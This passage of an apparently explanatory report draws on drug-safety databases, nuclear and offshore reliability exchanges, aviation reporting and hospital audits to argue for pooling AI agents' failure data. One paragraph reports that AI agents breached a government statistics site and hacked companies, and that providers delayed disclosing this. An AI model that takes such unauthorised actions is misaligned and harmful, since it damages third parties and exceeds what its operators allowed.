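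Data mining might also have helped with Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires of an implanted heart defibrillator. The leads could fracture and cause unnecessary shocks. A later analysis found that data mining could have flagged the problem in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did, though this is easier to show in hindsight, when the analyst knows which product to examine.

### Missing reports and publicity

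Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and checked how many had been reported. A median of 94% were unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. Canada's monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

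A regulator can't correct for underreporting by multiplying every count by the same number, because the share of reactions that go unreported varies. If 94% go unreported, 20 reports represent about 333 reactions. The same 20 reports represent about 111 reactions if 82% go unreported, and 1,000 if 98% do.

The PRR avoids this problem if the same share of every reaction to every drug goes unreported, because the missing share then cancels out. Publicity breaks that assumption. Suppose drug X has two liver failures among 982 reports and a PRR of 1.0. A newspaper then links it to liver failure, and doctors become ten times as likely to report such cases. The two reports become 20, the total becomes 1,000, and the PRR becomes 9.9. These are the same figures as in the first example, but here the drug is no more dangerous than any other.

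New Zealand received 14 reports about the thyroid drug Eltroxin in about 30 years, then roughly 1,400 in the 18 months after the manufacturer changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and the news media covered patients' complaints. Some patients may have felt worse on the new tablets, but that can hardly explain a 2,000-fold rise in monthly reports when the active ingredient was the same.

A surge in reports can have several causes at once. COVID-19 vaccines account for 58% of all reports since 1990 in VAERS, the US vaccine database. Mass vaccination explains much of this, and public attention probably explains some, but the reports alone don't show how much each contributed.

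The people who report also differ between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers submitted 53% of FAERS reports, while physicians submitted 71% of those in Japan's database. A reaction that patients notice and doctors tend to dismiss could therefore look more common in the United States than in Japan, even if it isn't.

### Sentinel and the number of people exposed

Unlike reports, the US Sentinel system shows how many people took a drug and for how long. It grew out of a 2007 law and relies mainly on health insurance claims. Insurers pay for prescriptions and hospital stays, so their records show who received a drug and who later went to the hospital, whether or not anyone suspected a connection.

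Each participating insurer or health system converts its records into a common data model, a shared format with the same tables, fields and codes. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating center sends the same program to the organizations that hold the data. Each runs it on its own computers and returns summary results, such as days of use and hospital admissions by age group, rather than patients' full records.

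After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa) in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding, some of it fatal. The older blood thinner warfarin also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had less reason to report it. In its white paper, the FDA mentions the questions about Pradaxa when it warns that a statistical association between a drug and a harm can have explanations other than the drug.

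In 2012, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran and warfarin. Dabigatran users had 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for warfarin users. For bleeding in the brain, the figures were 0.8 and 2.4. The rates provided no evidence that dabigatran caused more bleeding than warfarin, although the reports had made it look unusually dangerous.

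The 2012 comparison was also flawed because it did not adjust for differences between patients, and those starting warfarin may have been older or sicker. In 2014, the FDA published results from more than 134,000 Medicare patients, adjusted for such differences. Dabigatran users had about 28% more major stomach and bowel bleeding than warfarin users, but about two-thirds less bleeding in the brain. The main clinical trial before approval had already found the extra stomach and bowel bleeding, which the 2012 comparison missed. A comparison of two AI agents could go wrong in the same way if it ignores differences in the tasks they were given, however many tasks it covers.

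### Applying this to agents

Standard terms would be the easiest part of drug safety monitoring to copy. FAERS, EudraVigilance and VigiBase all code reactions with MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 MedDRA terms across four databases, and only 4% of them appeared in just one database. AI agents have no equivalent dictionary, but retailers could start with a short list of terms, such as "paid twice" and "refunded outside policy".

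Drug companies' duty to report could also apply to the providers of AI agents. Like a drug company, a provider can receive complaints from customers who never speak to one another. A rule could require it to report serious, unexpected failures within 15 days and include the agent's version. Providers would first have to publish a list of known failures, just as drug labels list known side effects, to make clear which failures are unexpected.

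Requiring suppliers to search the pooled reports for signals may be less useful. From 2018 to 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies monitored EudraVigilance for signals about selected drugs. Regulators received 61 separate signal notifications from companies and considered 13 valid, but confirmed only one. Regulators were already screening the same reports, so companies had little chance of finding a signal first.

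When reports suggest that a drug may cause harm, regulators follow up with case reviews and larger studies. Similar follow-up would cost much less for AI agents. A retailer can replay an agent's failed refund 100 times in a test system, changing one detail at a time, while a doctor may have good reason not to give a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns.

Old reports about a drug remain useful because the drug stays the same. Doctors had used propylthiouracil to treat children with an overactive thyroid for over 60 years, and old reports helped the FDA show that it was more dangerous to the liver than the usual alternative. An agent may change within months, before enough reports arrive. Flu vaccines are a closer comparison because their makers update them regularly, and the Fluzone signal concerned one season's vaccine. An agent database would have to detect problems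 as quickly as flu vaccine monitoring does and record each agent's version, as drug reports record lot numbers.

Agents keep logs, which patients rarely do, so deployers can count all the tasks an agent handled as well as the failures people report. Retailers could keep their logs in a common format, run the same query and return the number of tasks and failures for each agent version and type of refund, which partial pooling needs. Drug injuries can show up in hospital bills, but wrong refunds leave no similar record, so the query would have to take its failures from random audits. Spontaneous reports would still help to find failures that nobody had thought to look for.

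## How industrial reliability exchanges work

Nuclear plants, oil companies and airlines have pooled reliability records for decades. Most of their exchanges record how often equipment failed and also how much members used it, which drug regulators' databases of reports leave out. The US nuclear industry is the closest model for AI agents, because each plant can combine the industry's record with its own by partial pooling, and researchers have compared the resulting estimates with later failures.

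### From a plant's log to an industry average

Nuclear plants keep standby pumps for emergencies. Each starts only about 20 times a year, mostly in tests, so even a plant with ten of them needs years to learn much about a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. US plants report their equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

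St. Germain (2014) reports in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* that INPO's data go every quarter to Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, under a contract between INPO and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The laboratory may publish industry averages, but it doesn't publish failure reports that could be traced to a plant. Only NRC staff and plant operators that belong to INPO can get the software that calculates failure rates from the underlying data. The public can use a similar calculator, but it isn't connected to INPO's records.

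Plants don't write their reports with statistics in mind, so engineers at the laboratory reclassify the failures they need. A second engineer checks each record. Twice a year, software picks a random sample of records for another review. The laboratory files documents by plant and date, which helps it avoid counting the same failure twice.

The exchange is equally careful with exposure data. Plants report how often their equipment starts and how long it runs, and the laboratory corrects or removes suspicious figures. To track when reactors are operating, it uses the plants' monthly reports and the NRC's daily morning call to every plant. Plants with no failures therefore still contribute data. Idaho National Laboratory's *System Study* of emergency power used starts, running hours and failures from 1998 to 2024 at 93 reactors.

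### One pump's figures

Between 2006 and 2020, standby motor-driven pumps failed to start 227 times in 410,593 attempts, or about once in 1,800. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, turn this record into a Beta(2.07, 3,520) prior, which is equivalent to about two failures in 3,522 attempts. The prior gives the record less than a hundredth of its full weight because failure rates differ between plants. The standard deviation between plants is about 70% of the average failure rate, as it is among the five refund retailers.

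The prior's strength varies greatly by kind of failure. The last column below shows how much weight a plant's own record would get after 600 attempts.

| Failure | Industry record | Prior | Weight on the plant's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby pump doesn't start | 227 in 410,593 | Beta(2.07, 3,520) | 15% |
| Emergency diesel generator doesn't start | 136 in 61,363 | Beta(23.8, 10,700) | 5% |
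| Air-operated valve doesn't close | 27 in 165,942 | Beta(0.638, 3,380) | 15% |
| Air-operated valve doesn't open | 50 in 165,942 | Beta(50.5, 166,000) | 0.4% |

Ma and colleagues say a plant should check that one of these priors is consistent with its own data before using it. Under the pump prior, a plant has a 72% chance of no failures in 600 attempts and only about a 1% chance of three or more. A plant with three failures should look for a cause before pooling. If it pooled without doing so, it would replace its observed failure rate of 0.5% with an estimate of 0.12%.

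The last two rows cover the same valves, but the plant's record gets about 40 times as much weight for closing as for opening. For opening, the laboratory used complete pooling with the Jeffreys prior, as it does when its partial pooling calculation gives either no result or an extremely wide prior. Complete pooling is risky in the second case because a very wide prior can be a sign that plants differ a lot. A plant whose valves failed to open three times in 600 attempts (0.5%) would get a pooled estimate of 0.03%, almost exactly the industry average. Users of an exchange therefore need to know how it produced each prior.

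The laboratory estimates the rate of rare, severe failures from the rate of minor ones. For example, large pump leaks (more than 50 gallons a minute) are too rare to estimate from data on one type of component. An earlier study of several types found that large leaks occurred about 0.07 times as often as small ones. Pumps have a small leak about once in 5 million hours, so the laboratory estimates one large leak in about 72 million hours. Retailers could similarly pool data on what share of overpayments exceed $10,000. But this method works only if large and small failures have the same causes, and an agent that sends $20,000 to a stranger may have a different fault from one that miscalculates a discount.

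The laboratory has also had to decide whether to count test results. For relief valves, it used to combine them with data from real use, but it now includes only occasions when a plant actually needed the valve, since these better represent how valves perform in service. That can leave very little data. One group of safety valves had four real demands in 33 years and failed to close in two of them. The published failure rate of 4.1% depends mostly on a prior with the weight of about 56 demands. An exchange for agents would also have to choose between plentiful benchmark results and scarcer results from real work.

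Old records can also mislead. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains that plants have become more reliable since the 1980s, so the latest averages use only the most recent 15 years of data. The laboratory updates the averages every four or five years and planned the next update for around 2026, according to its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*. That schedule is reasonable for pumps but too slow for AI agents.

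### Checking pooled estimates against later failures

The industry puts these averages into risk models of individual plants, according to Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*. *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav, 2018) tested whether pooling makes estimates for individual plants more accurate. It examined pumps, compressors, chillers, air-handling units and accumulators that failed while running. The researchers used nine methods to estimate each plant's failure rate from its records for 1998–2000, then compared the estimates with the plant's actual rate over 2001–2015.

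Three methods did best, with errors sometimes about half those of estimates based only on the plant's own record. Two were forms of partial pooling, and the third was the industry average, which does not use the plant's own record. The industry average's success surprised the researchers because a chi-square test had already ruled out equal failure rates across plants.

In the refund example, if the five retailers' prior is right, the failure rate a company measures from 50 of its own refunds will typically be off by 2.0 percentage points, the group's average by 1.4, and the partially pooled estimate by 1.1. So the average can be more accurate than a very short local record even if it is wrong for every company. In this model, a company's own record becomes more accurate than the average only after about 100 refunds, when its credibility weight passes one half.

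Several standard forms of partial pooling, including one that matches averages and variances as the refund company did, ranked in the middle with the plant-only estimates, possibly because three years of rare failures were too little data to measure the spread between plants. The worst results came from applying supposedly neutral priors to each plant's own data. For a single pump that ran for three years without failing, the Jeffreys prior gives a failure rate about eight times the recent industry average for pumps that normally run.

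Even the most accurate method was less accurate than the plant-only estimate at many plants. This happened at 33 of 99 plants for motor-driven pumps, and the share for other components ranged from 3 of 22 plants for chillers to 12 of 29 for compressors. Gribok and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be particularly severe at plants with unusually high failure rates, and that nobody can tell in advance which plants will get worse estimates.

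Pooling probably made the estimates for some of the 33 plants less accurate by chance, because a plant-only estimate based on a few failures is sometimes close to the truth. In the refund model, partial pooling is less accurate on average only for companies with true failure rates below about 0.5% (about one company in ten) or above about 7% (fewer than one in 100).

Pooling is riskiest for the few companies whose failure rates are above the range. If an agent fails on 10% of a company's refunds, the pooled estimate will average only 4.7% after 50 refunds and 8.7% after 500. The company may therefore stop reviewing the agent while it still fails on one refund in ten. If an agent is unusually reliable at a company, the pooled estimate will be too high, but this mostly leads to unnecessary review.

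Pooling is therefore more useful to an insurer or regulator than to any single deployer. An insurer covering 99 companies gains if the total error falls, even if a third of the estimates get worse. A deployer is affected by the error in its own estimate, so one that expects unusually difficult refunds has the most reason to adjust for them or use a prior that loses influence when it conflicts with the deployer's own data.

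The test is limited evidence for autonomy decisions. It measured the accuracy of estimates but not whether their uncertainty ranges were right, so it can't show how far to trust a pooled upper bound. It also treated each plant's failure rate over the later 15 years as its true rate, although plants were improving and some had few failures even over that period.

### OREDA and a common definition of failure

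The Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data project (OREDA) began in 1981 in cooperation with Norway's petroleum regulator. It first covered safety equipment, and oil companies soon expanded it to other equipment on and below the sea. Eisinger and Clavé (2018), in *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection*, say that the project has had between 7 and 11 member companies. OREDA now lists five: BP, Equinor, Gassco, Petrobras and TotalEnergies.

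Members share a detailed database. Anyone else can buy a handbook of summary figures, which has appeared in six editions since 1984. The 2015 edition covers 25 classes of equipment, and the database covers more, such as cranes and fire-water systems. Eisinger and Clavé admit that data specific to an installation are often better but say such data rarely exist.

OREDA counts a failure when an item partly or completely loses its ability to do its job. The count includes faults that need repair, even if inspectors find them before anything stops working, but excludes planned maintenance and shutdowns with an outside cause. A failure is critical if the equipment immediately stops doing its job, degraded if it still works but less well, and incipient if a flaw has had no effect yet. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer would have a critical failure. One that pays the right amount only on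 the third attempt would have a degraded failure, and one that relies on an out-of-date policy but happens to reach the right answer would have an incipient failure.

Members also agree on where each piece of equipment begins and ends. A diagram shows which parts belong to a compressor, for example, so companies don't differ on whether to attribute a fault to the compressor or the power supply. Agents need such a boundary even more. If a refund fails because the payment system is down, one retailer may count the failure against the agent and another may not. OREDA's work led to ISO 14224, an international standard for collecting and exchanging reliability and maintenance data, so companies outside the project can keep records the same way.

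OREDA's estimator is useful when one member has a much longer record than the others. Suppose three installations run the same kind of pump:

| Installation | Failures | Million hours | Failures per million hours | Share of all hours | OREDA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 36% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8% | 32% |
| C | 20 | 1 | 20 | 8% | 32% |

Complete pooling gives 430 failures in 12 million hours, or 35.8 per million, which mostly describes installation A. OREDA instead averages the three installations' failure rates, weighting each in proportion to

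1/(v + m/t)

Here t is the installation's running time, m is the overall failure rate, and v is the variance of the true rates between installations. The term m/t is the variance due to chance. When records are long, m/t is small compared with v, so the installations get nearly equal weight. When installations barely differ, v is close to zero and the weights depend on running time, as in complete pooling. In this example, v is about 291, and the weighted average is 23.9 failures per million hours.

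Both averages are correct, but they have different uses. A company stocking spare parts for all three installations needs 35.8, because most of the running hours are at A. A company planning a fourth installation should start from 23.9, with a wide range around it. Similarly, if one retailer supplied most of the refunds in an exchange about AI agents, a small newcomer would need the average across retailers, not the average across refunds.

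### Power plants, airlines and banks

A voluntary exchange can become compulsory, as North America's Generating Availability Data System (GADS) did. The electric utility industry started it in 1982, building on data it had collected since 1963. Utilities had been using a common format for 30 years when reporting became mandatory in 2012. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the power grid, first required it for conventional generating units of at least 50 megawatts, and in 2013 for those of at least 20. GADS holds full operating histories for more than 5,800 units, including the hours when they ran without trouble.

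The US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) in 2007. MITRE operates it and also runs a channel for sharing AI incidents. Airlines supply data recorded during flights and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff, who have some protection from punishment for what they report. MITRE's analysts combine the two, and each airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing another airline's record.

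Flight recorders capture uneventful flights as well as events that no one reports, such as an unstable approach that ended in a safe landing. Staff reports can explain why the crew had difficulty. An agent's logs could serve the same purpose as flight recorders, but people would still have to identify which of the agent's payments were wrong.

Banks exchange data on operational losses, such as those from fraud, processing errors and system failures, through ORX, an association founded in 2002. Members report losses of at least €20,000 and receive data on other members' losses with the banks' names removed. ORX also collects data on members' income, which gives a rough measure of exposure, but it doesn't count the payments and trades that went well.

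A loss at a huge bank may be far larger than anything a small one could suffer, so banks often scale it:

scaled loss = original loss × (own income/other bank's income)^a

The exponent a measures how strongly losses grow with a bank's size. If it is 0.25, a bank with one-sixteenth the income of a bank that lost €1 million would scale that loss down to €500,000. If it were 1, the scaled loss would be €62,500. Banks have to estimate the exponent from data, and it may differ between fraud and system failures.

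Retailers would need a different adjustment. Failure rates already account for how many refunds each retailer handles, but the average loss per failure depends on what the retailer sells. A jeweler shouldn't use a bookshop's loss per failure, even if their agents fail equally often.

| Exchange | Who holds the data | What members see | Exposure recorded? | Reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
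| US nuclear plants | INPO, with a copy at Idaho National Laboratory | Industry averages and software for analyzing the underlying data | Yes, starts and running hours | No, but every US plant reports |
| OREDA | The project, through a contractor | Detailed database; outsiders can buy the handbook | Yes, operating time | No |
| GADS | NERC | Statistics for groups of similar units | Yes, full operating histories | Yes, for conventional units of at least 20 megawatts |
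| ASIAS | MITRE | Their own results against industry benchmarks | Yes, for flights with recorded data | No |
| ORX | ORX | Individual losses without banks' names | Only roughly, through income | No, but members must follow ORX's reporting rules |

### What an exchange for agents would need

An exchange for agents would need an operator that neither sells the agent nor competes with its users. The operator would also have to classify every member's failures by the same rules. Idaho National Laboratory assigns two engineers to each record, but doing that for millions of refunds would be expensive. Retailers could instead send their task counts automatically and have people classify only the failures and a random sample of the other cases.

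Members should send a report every month, even when they have found no failures. Otherwise the operator can't distinguish a retailer with a faultless agent from a retailer that has stopped looking for failures. Each report should include the number of tasks by agent version and type of refund, and the number the retailer audited.

The exchange should then publish the spread between deployers alongside the average. A newcomer that knows only the 2% average can't tell whether to give its own 50 refunds a weight of 9% or 71%. If the exchange has too few members to estimate the spread, it should say so rather than quietly switch to complete pooling, as the laboratory did for valves that fail to open.

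Agents change much faster than pumps, but they also do far more work. US nuclear plants took 15 years to record 410,593 attempts to start a standby pump. Ten retailers that each used agents to process 200 refunds a working day would reach that number in about ten months. They could have a useful record of a new version within weeks if they audited enough of its work. The exchange would have to update its estimates monthly and keep versions separate.

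An exchange for AI agents would also have to identify failures with a shared cause. St. Germain describes a separate database for cases in which two or more components fail close together in time for the same reason. For agents, the operator of the exchange could look for the same mistake, such as a bad refund, at several retailers soon after an update. It should count each bad refund and also record them together as one event with a common cause.

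An exchange must also attract members. INPO and OREDA reserve their most detailed data for members, which gives companies a reason to join. OREDA's history shows that a few large companies can be enough to start, but data from only five retailers would leave estimates of how much deployments differ very uncertain. An exchange for agents could begin with a shared format and a few members, and publish cautious estimates until more join.

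## Why organizations withhold failure data and what changes that

The five retailers sent their records because the refund company asked for them, but real companies have good reasons to refuse. Before a company can share its results, someone has to audit the agent's work, sort the results by version and refund type, and get a lawyer to approve the release. Customers who hear that a shop's agent got 4.1% of refunds wrong won't know that other shops never measured their own error rates. A plaintiff could use the record to show that the company knew about a fault, and a regulator could ask why the agent kept running. Rivals would learn which faults to look for without paying to find them.

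Companies that have suffered cyberattacks have similar worries. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists fears of breaking privacy or antitrust laws, losing sales or share value, and helping competitors that give nothing in return.

### Providers and their contracts

Providers see more of an agent's work than any deployer does, but they also sell the agent, so they gain if its record looks good. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar conflict of interest after 1981, when the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking. The agency often cited a falling number of near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe, when near collisions were in fact rising. As Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety*, a consumer group then obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's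 nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The FAA raised its counts from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

Reports entered the database only after an inspector had investigated them, and some were never investigated, so the database could omit failures without anyone falsifying anything. An organization that is satisfied with its reported numbers has little reason to look for missing failures.

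AI providers still have much control over what they disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics site, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. OpenAI later apologized to Australia. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, it published a report and allowed an outside investigation. Providers can be open about failures, but other companies can't count on them to be.

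A provider could also try to bar customers from publishing results, as some database vendors have done for decades. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no such ban. They treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so a retailer may share them. Anthropic may pass them only to its staff, agents and advisers. Sharing full transcripts is riskier for the retailer than sharing counts, because the terms forbid customers from helping anyone use the service to train a competing model. The terms also require the retailer to keep Anthropic's confidential information private, which could include details of an unreleased model.

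Anthropic's terms require customers to consider in good faith any request for a public quote or joint marketing, but nothing comparable encourages them to publish failures. Particular services have additional terms, and Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice. A deployer should therefore check its whole contract, especially if it negotiated its own or buys the agent from another provider.

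### Ten firms and a free-rider problem

Suppose ten firms use the same agent. Contributing a record costs a firm $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to each of the other nine. The contribution creates $72,000 of benefit, but none of it goes to the firm that pays. If firms can use the pool without contributing, each does best to contribute nothing. All ten then get nothing, although each would be $42,000 better off if they all contributed.

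Limiting access to contributors changes the calculation:

| Other firms contributing | Stays out, open pool | Stays out, contributors-only pool | Contributes to either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$30,000 |
| 3 | $24,000 | $0 | −$6,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 9 | $72,000 | $0 | $42,000 |

With nine other contributors, a firm pays $30,000 for access worth $72,000. But a firm that expects fewer than four others to join should stay out, so the pool may never start. At least five firms have to commit together, or someone has to cover the early members' losses. In the 2014 version of its report, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes a bill that would have given companies a tax credit for the full cost of joining a cybersecurity exchange. The credit would help a pool start, but it would reward companies for joining, not for supplying useful data. CRS also suggests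 that informal networks may discourage free riding because they can cut off "takers".

The equal costs and benefits in the example are unrealistic. The refund company spends only about $5,000 a year on review, so it would not pay $30,000 to find out whether it could stop. An exchange that wants small members would have to charge them less or do the auditing for them. Later records are also worth less than earlier ones, because partial pooling limits how much weight the group's data can get. If access depends on contributing, a firm may send the cheapest record that qualifies, so the exchange would need to set a minimum number of audited tasks.

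Competition may make organizations more or less willing to share failure data. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modeled rival firms that decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share with each other. In their model, sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes, even though close rivals might seem to have the most to hide. Sharing also encourages the firms to spend more on security. These results depend on customers responding to better security, and customers may not respond to a drop in refund errors that they never see.

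Lending provides evidence about what leads organizations to share data. A lender that joins a credit bureau can see how other lenders' borrowers repay, but its rivals can then see how its own borrowers repay. *How voluntary information sharing systems form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2022) studied a new US bureau for business loans. Lenders that initially stayed out lost borrowers to those that joined, which eventually pushed them to join too. An earlier draft, *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (2016), found that other lenders' data affected which markets a lender specialized in only once that lender was a member, so restricting access to members seems to have worked.

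Retailers would probably have less incentive to join an exchange for agent data than lenders have to join a credit bureau. A lender can use a bureau's data to win a rival's customers, while a retailer would mainly save on review and avoid some losses. Retailers would have more to lose by staying out if insurers or large customers started asking for evidence of an agent's reliability.

### When the worst records stay out

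The companies with the worst records have the most to fear from sharing them. Suppose half of all deployers have a failure rate of 1% and the other half 4%, and all handle the same number of tasks. The true average is 2.5%. If the first group reports with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.3, the average in the pool is

(0.9 × 1% + 0.3 × 4%)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 1.75%

More members would not correct this. A pool of 10,000 deployers would give 1.75% very precisely.

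The bias is large enough to change the refund company's decision. Fitting the Beta model to all the deployers gives an s of about 107, and fitting it only to those that report gives about 101. After 50 clean refunds, the company's estimate would be 1.7% with the full data and 1.2% with the pool. If each bad refund loses $160, the threshold for keeping review is about 1.6%, so the company would keep review if it used the full data and drop it if it used the pool.

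An exchange could detect the problem by counting who is missing. In this example, 60% of deployers report, and the missing 40% have an average failure rate of 3.6%. The provider could tell the exchange how many customers use its agent. The exchange could then pick a few non-members at random and pay for audits of their work. If they refused, it could at least publish the share of deployers in the pool and show how the average would change if the rest failed two or three times as often.

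### Duties to report and payers that demand data

A legal duty to report failures can fall far short of solving free riding and selective reporting, as US hospitals show. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) took a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and had reviewers search their medical records for harm caused by care. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traced 266 of these events. Hospitals had recorded only 94 in their own systems. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and they reported five.

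States received reports of only one of the eight events that hospitals should have reported to them. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate (the 95% range for the share reported is roughly 12% to 62%), and the inspector general counted an event as unreported even if the hospital didn't know about it. Even so, hospitals clearly failed to report many events that the law required them to, just as most drug reactions go unreported.

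Some federal rules also show what happens when an insurer demands data. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, can cut payments to hospitals that don't report certain infections. Hospitals reported four of the nine sampled infections that qualified for reporting. One hospital left out an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. This may have been an honest mistake, but HHS OIG had already warned that hospitals might be departing from the federal definitions in ways that lower their counts.

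A private insurer that covers AI agents could ask for task counts and audit results before renewing a policy. But if a high failure rate raised the premium, a retailer would gain by classifying an agent's bad refund as a customer's error. The insurer could reduce this incentive by basing the discount, at least in the first year, on how well the retailer audits rather than how few failures it finds.

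Current AI incident laws, which cover much more serious events, also have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face breach met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. It recommends requiring reports of near misses, specifying what data developers must preserve, and having independent investigators examine serious cases.

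### Immunity and a neutral holder

Pilots who report a near collision may be admitting that they broke a rule. In 1975, the FAA offered immunity from discipline to pilots and controllers who reported safety problems promptly, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. The main pilots' union was skeptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the FAA's own chronology, reproduced in *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2007). *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that many in aviation believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. The program ran for about a year without result.

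In 1976, NASA took over the reports. It had no power to punish pilots, and after an analyst finished with a report, it removed anything that could identify the pilot before adding the report to its database. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year, while the system's designers had expected 2,000. The FAA had offered immunity both before and after the change, so moving the reports to a neutral agency probably accounted for much of the difference. The FAA had also persuaded the main aviation organizations to recommend the new system, which may have contributed.

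According to the FAA, immunity for reported incidents blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. One airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. At the time, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, even people who hadn't filed it. But critics of the FAA's figures reasonably objected that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the agency had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed.

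The FAA tried to abolish the immunity in 1979 but, after protests, accepted a narrower version that now protects only the person who files the report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the current conditions: the violation was inadvertent, it involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence, the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years, and the person filed a report within ten days. When these conditions are met, the FAA can still record a violation, but it does not fine the person or suspend their license.

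People kept reporting after the immunity was narrowed. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, although more air traffic and online forms probably account for some of the growth. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, says pilots often file to get the protection. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how much pilots fear punishment.

Making it safer to report failures can also make safety appear to worsen. When the FAA introduced non-punitive reporting for its staff and automatic detection at some sites, recorded near misses rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting, but government auditors doubted that better reporting explained all of it. An exchange that pools failure data on AI agents should expect a similar jump and warn members not to compare failure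 counts from before and after a change in how failures are reported or detected.

Confidentiality has drawbacks too. To win the aviation organizations' support in 1976, the FAA agreed to delete the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from the database. For agents, that would mean deleting the deployer and the version, and nobody could do partial pooling without them. NASA also destroys the original reports, so no one can later check how it coded them. It can alert others to a hazard but can't order them to fix it. A neutral holder with no product to sell can also run short of money. The system's director told InvestigateWest that the number of reports was reaching record highs while funding had been flat since 1997.

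A related program shows what can happen without a neutral holder. Airline employees can report their own violations to a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives. In 2006, a mechanic in El Paso died while two pilots ran an engine so he could look for an oil leak. The pilots applied to the program within 24 hours, and the committee, whose FAA member had once flown for the pilots' airline, accepted the case. DOT OIG's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the transportation department's inspector general, found that some committees treated the program as an amnesty. The same problems kept appearing in airlines' reports quarter after quarter.

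A regulator that wanted records of agents' failures could copy the narrower aviation rule. It could waive fines for a deployer that promptly reports an unintended failure, but still require the deployer to repay customers and fix the fault, and refuse a second waiver for the same fault. GovAI recommends piloting such protections for AI developers, which seems wise because a waiver that is too generous is hard to withdraw.

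### Legal privilege for patient-safety data

Hospitals worry more about lawsuits than about discipline. A 2005 US law lets them send reports and analyses of harm to patient safety organizations, which study the reports and advise their members. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over this material. The protection doesn't cover medical and billing records, so a patient who sues can still get the basic facts.

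In *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), HHS OIG concludes that the program has helped some hospitals but has fallen short nationally. Its 2019 review found that more than half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But these organizations don't have to share their data with the national database, and few do. Of the 44 known to work with hospitals, only three contributed in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organization told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 a year.

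Mistrust is part of the reason. State courts have interpreted the privilege differently, and some hospitals fear that the national database will pass their reports to officials who could punish them. The organizations also have little to gain, because the analyses they would get back are too general to be much use. About half of them don't use the standard format that the database requires. Privilege lowers the cost of sharing but doesn't give anyone a reason to share. In the ten-firm example, each firm would still do better by staying out of an open pool even if the cost of contributing fell from $30,000 to $5,000.

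Patient advocates raised a more serious objection when they told HHS OIG that hospitals may be reporting some events only to keep them from patients and families. OIG did not establish whether this happens. A similar law for AI agents could let a retailer keep a damaging log secret by sending it to an exchange. The law should protect the analysis that a retailer prepares for the exchange, but leave the agent's logs, the customer's complaint and the payment record available to courts.

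### Audits

Immunity and privilege don't show whether a member has reported all its failures. To find out, someone has to compare the reports with the underlying records, as the consumer group did with the FAA's files and the reviewers did with patients' charts. The consumer group needed only three regions to discredit the FAA's national figures, and the reviewers needed only a sample of 770 patients to show how much hospitals were missing.

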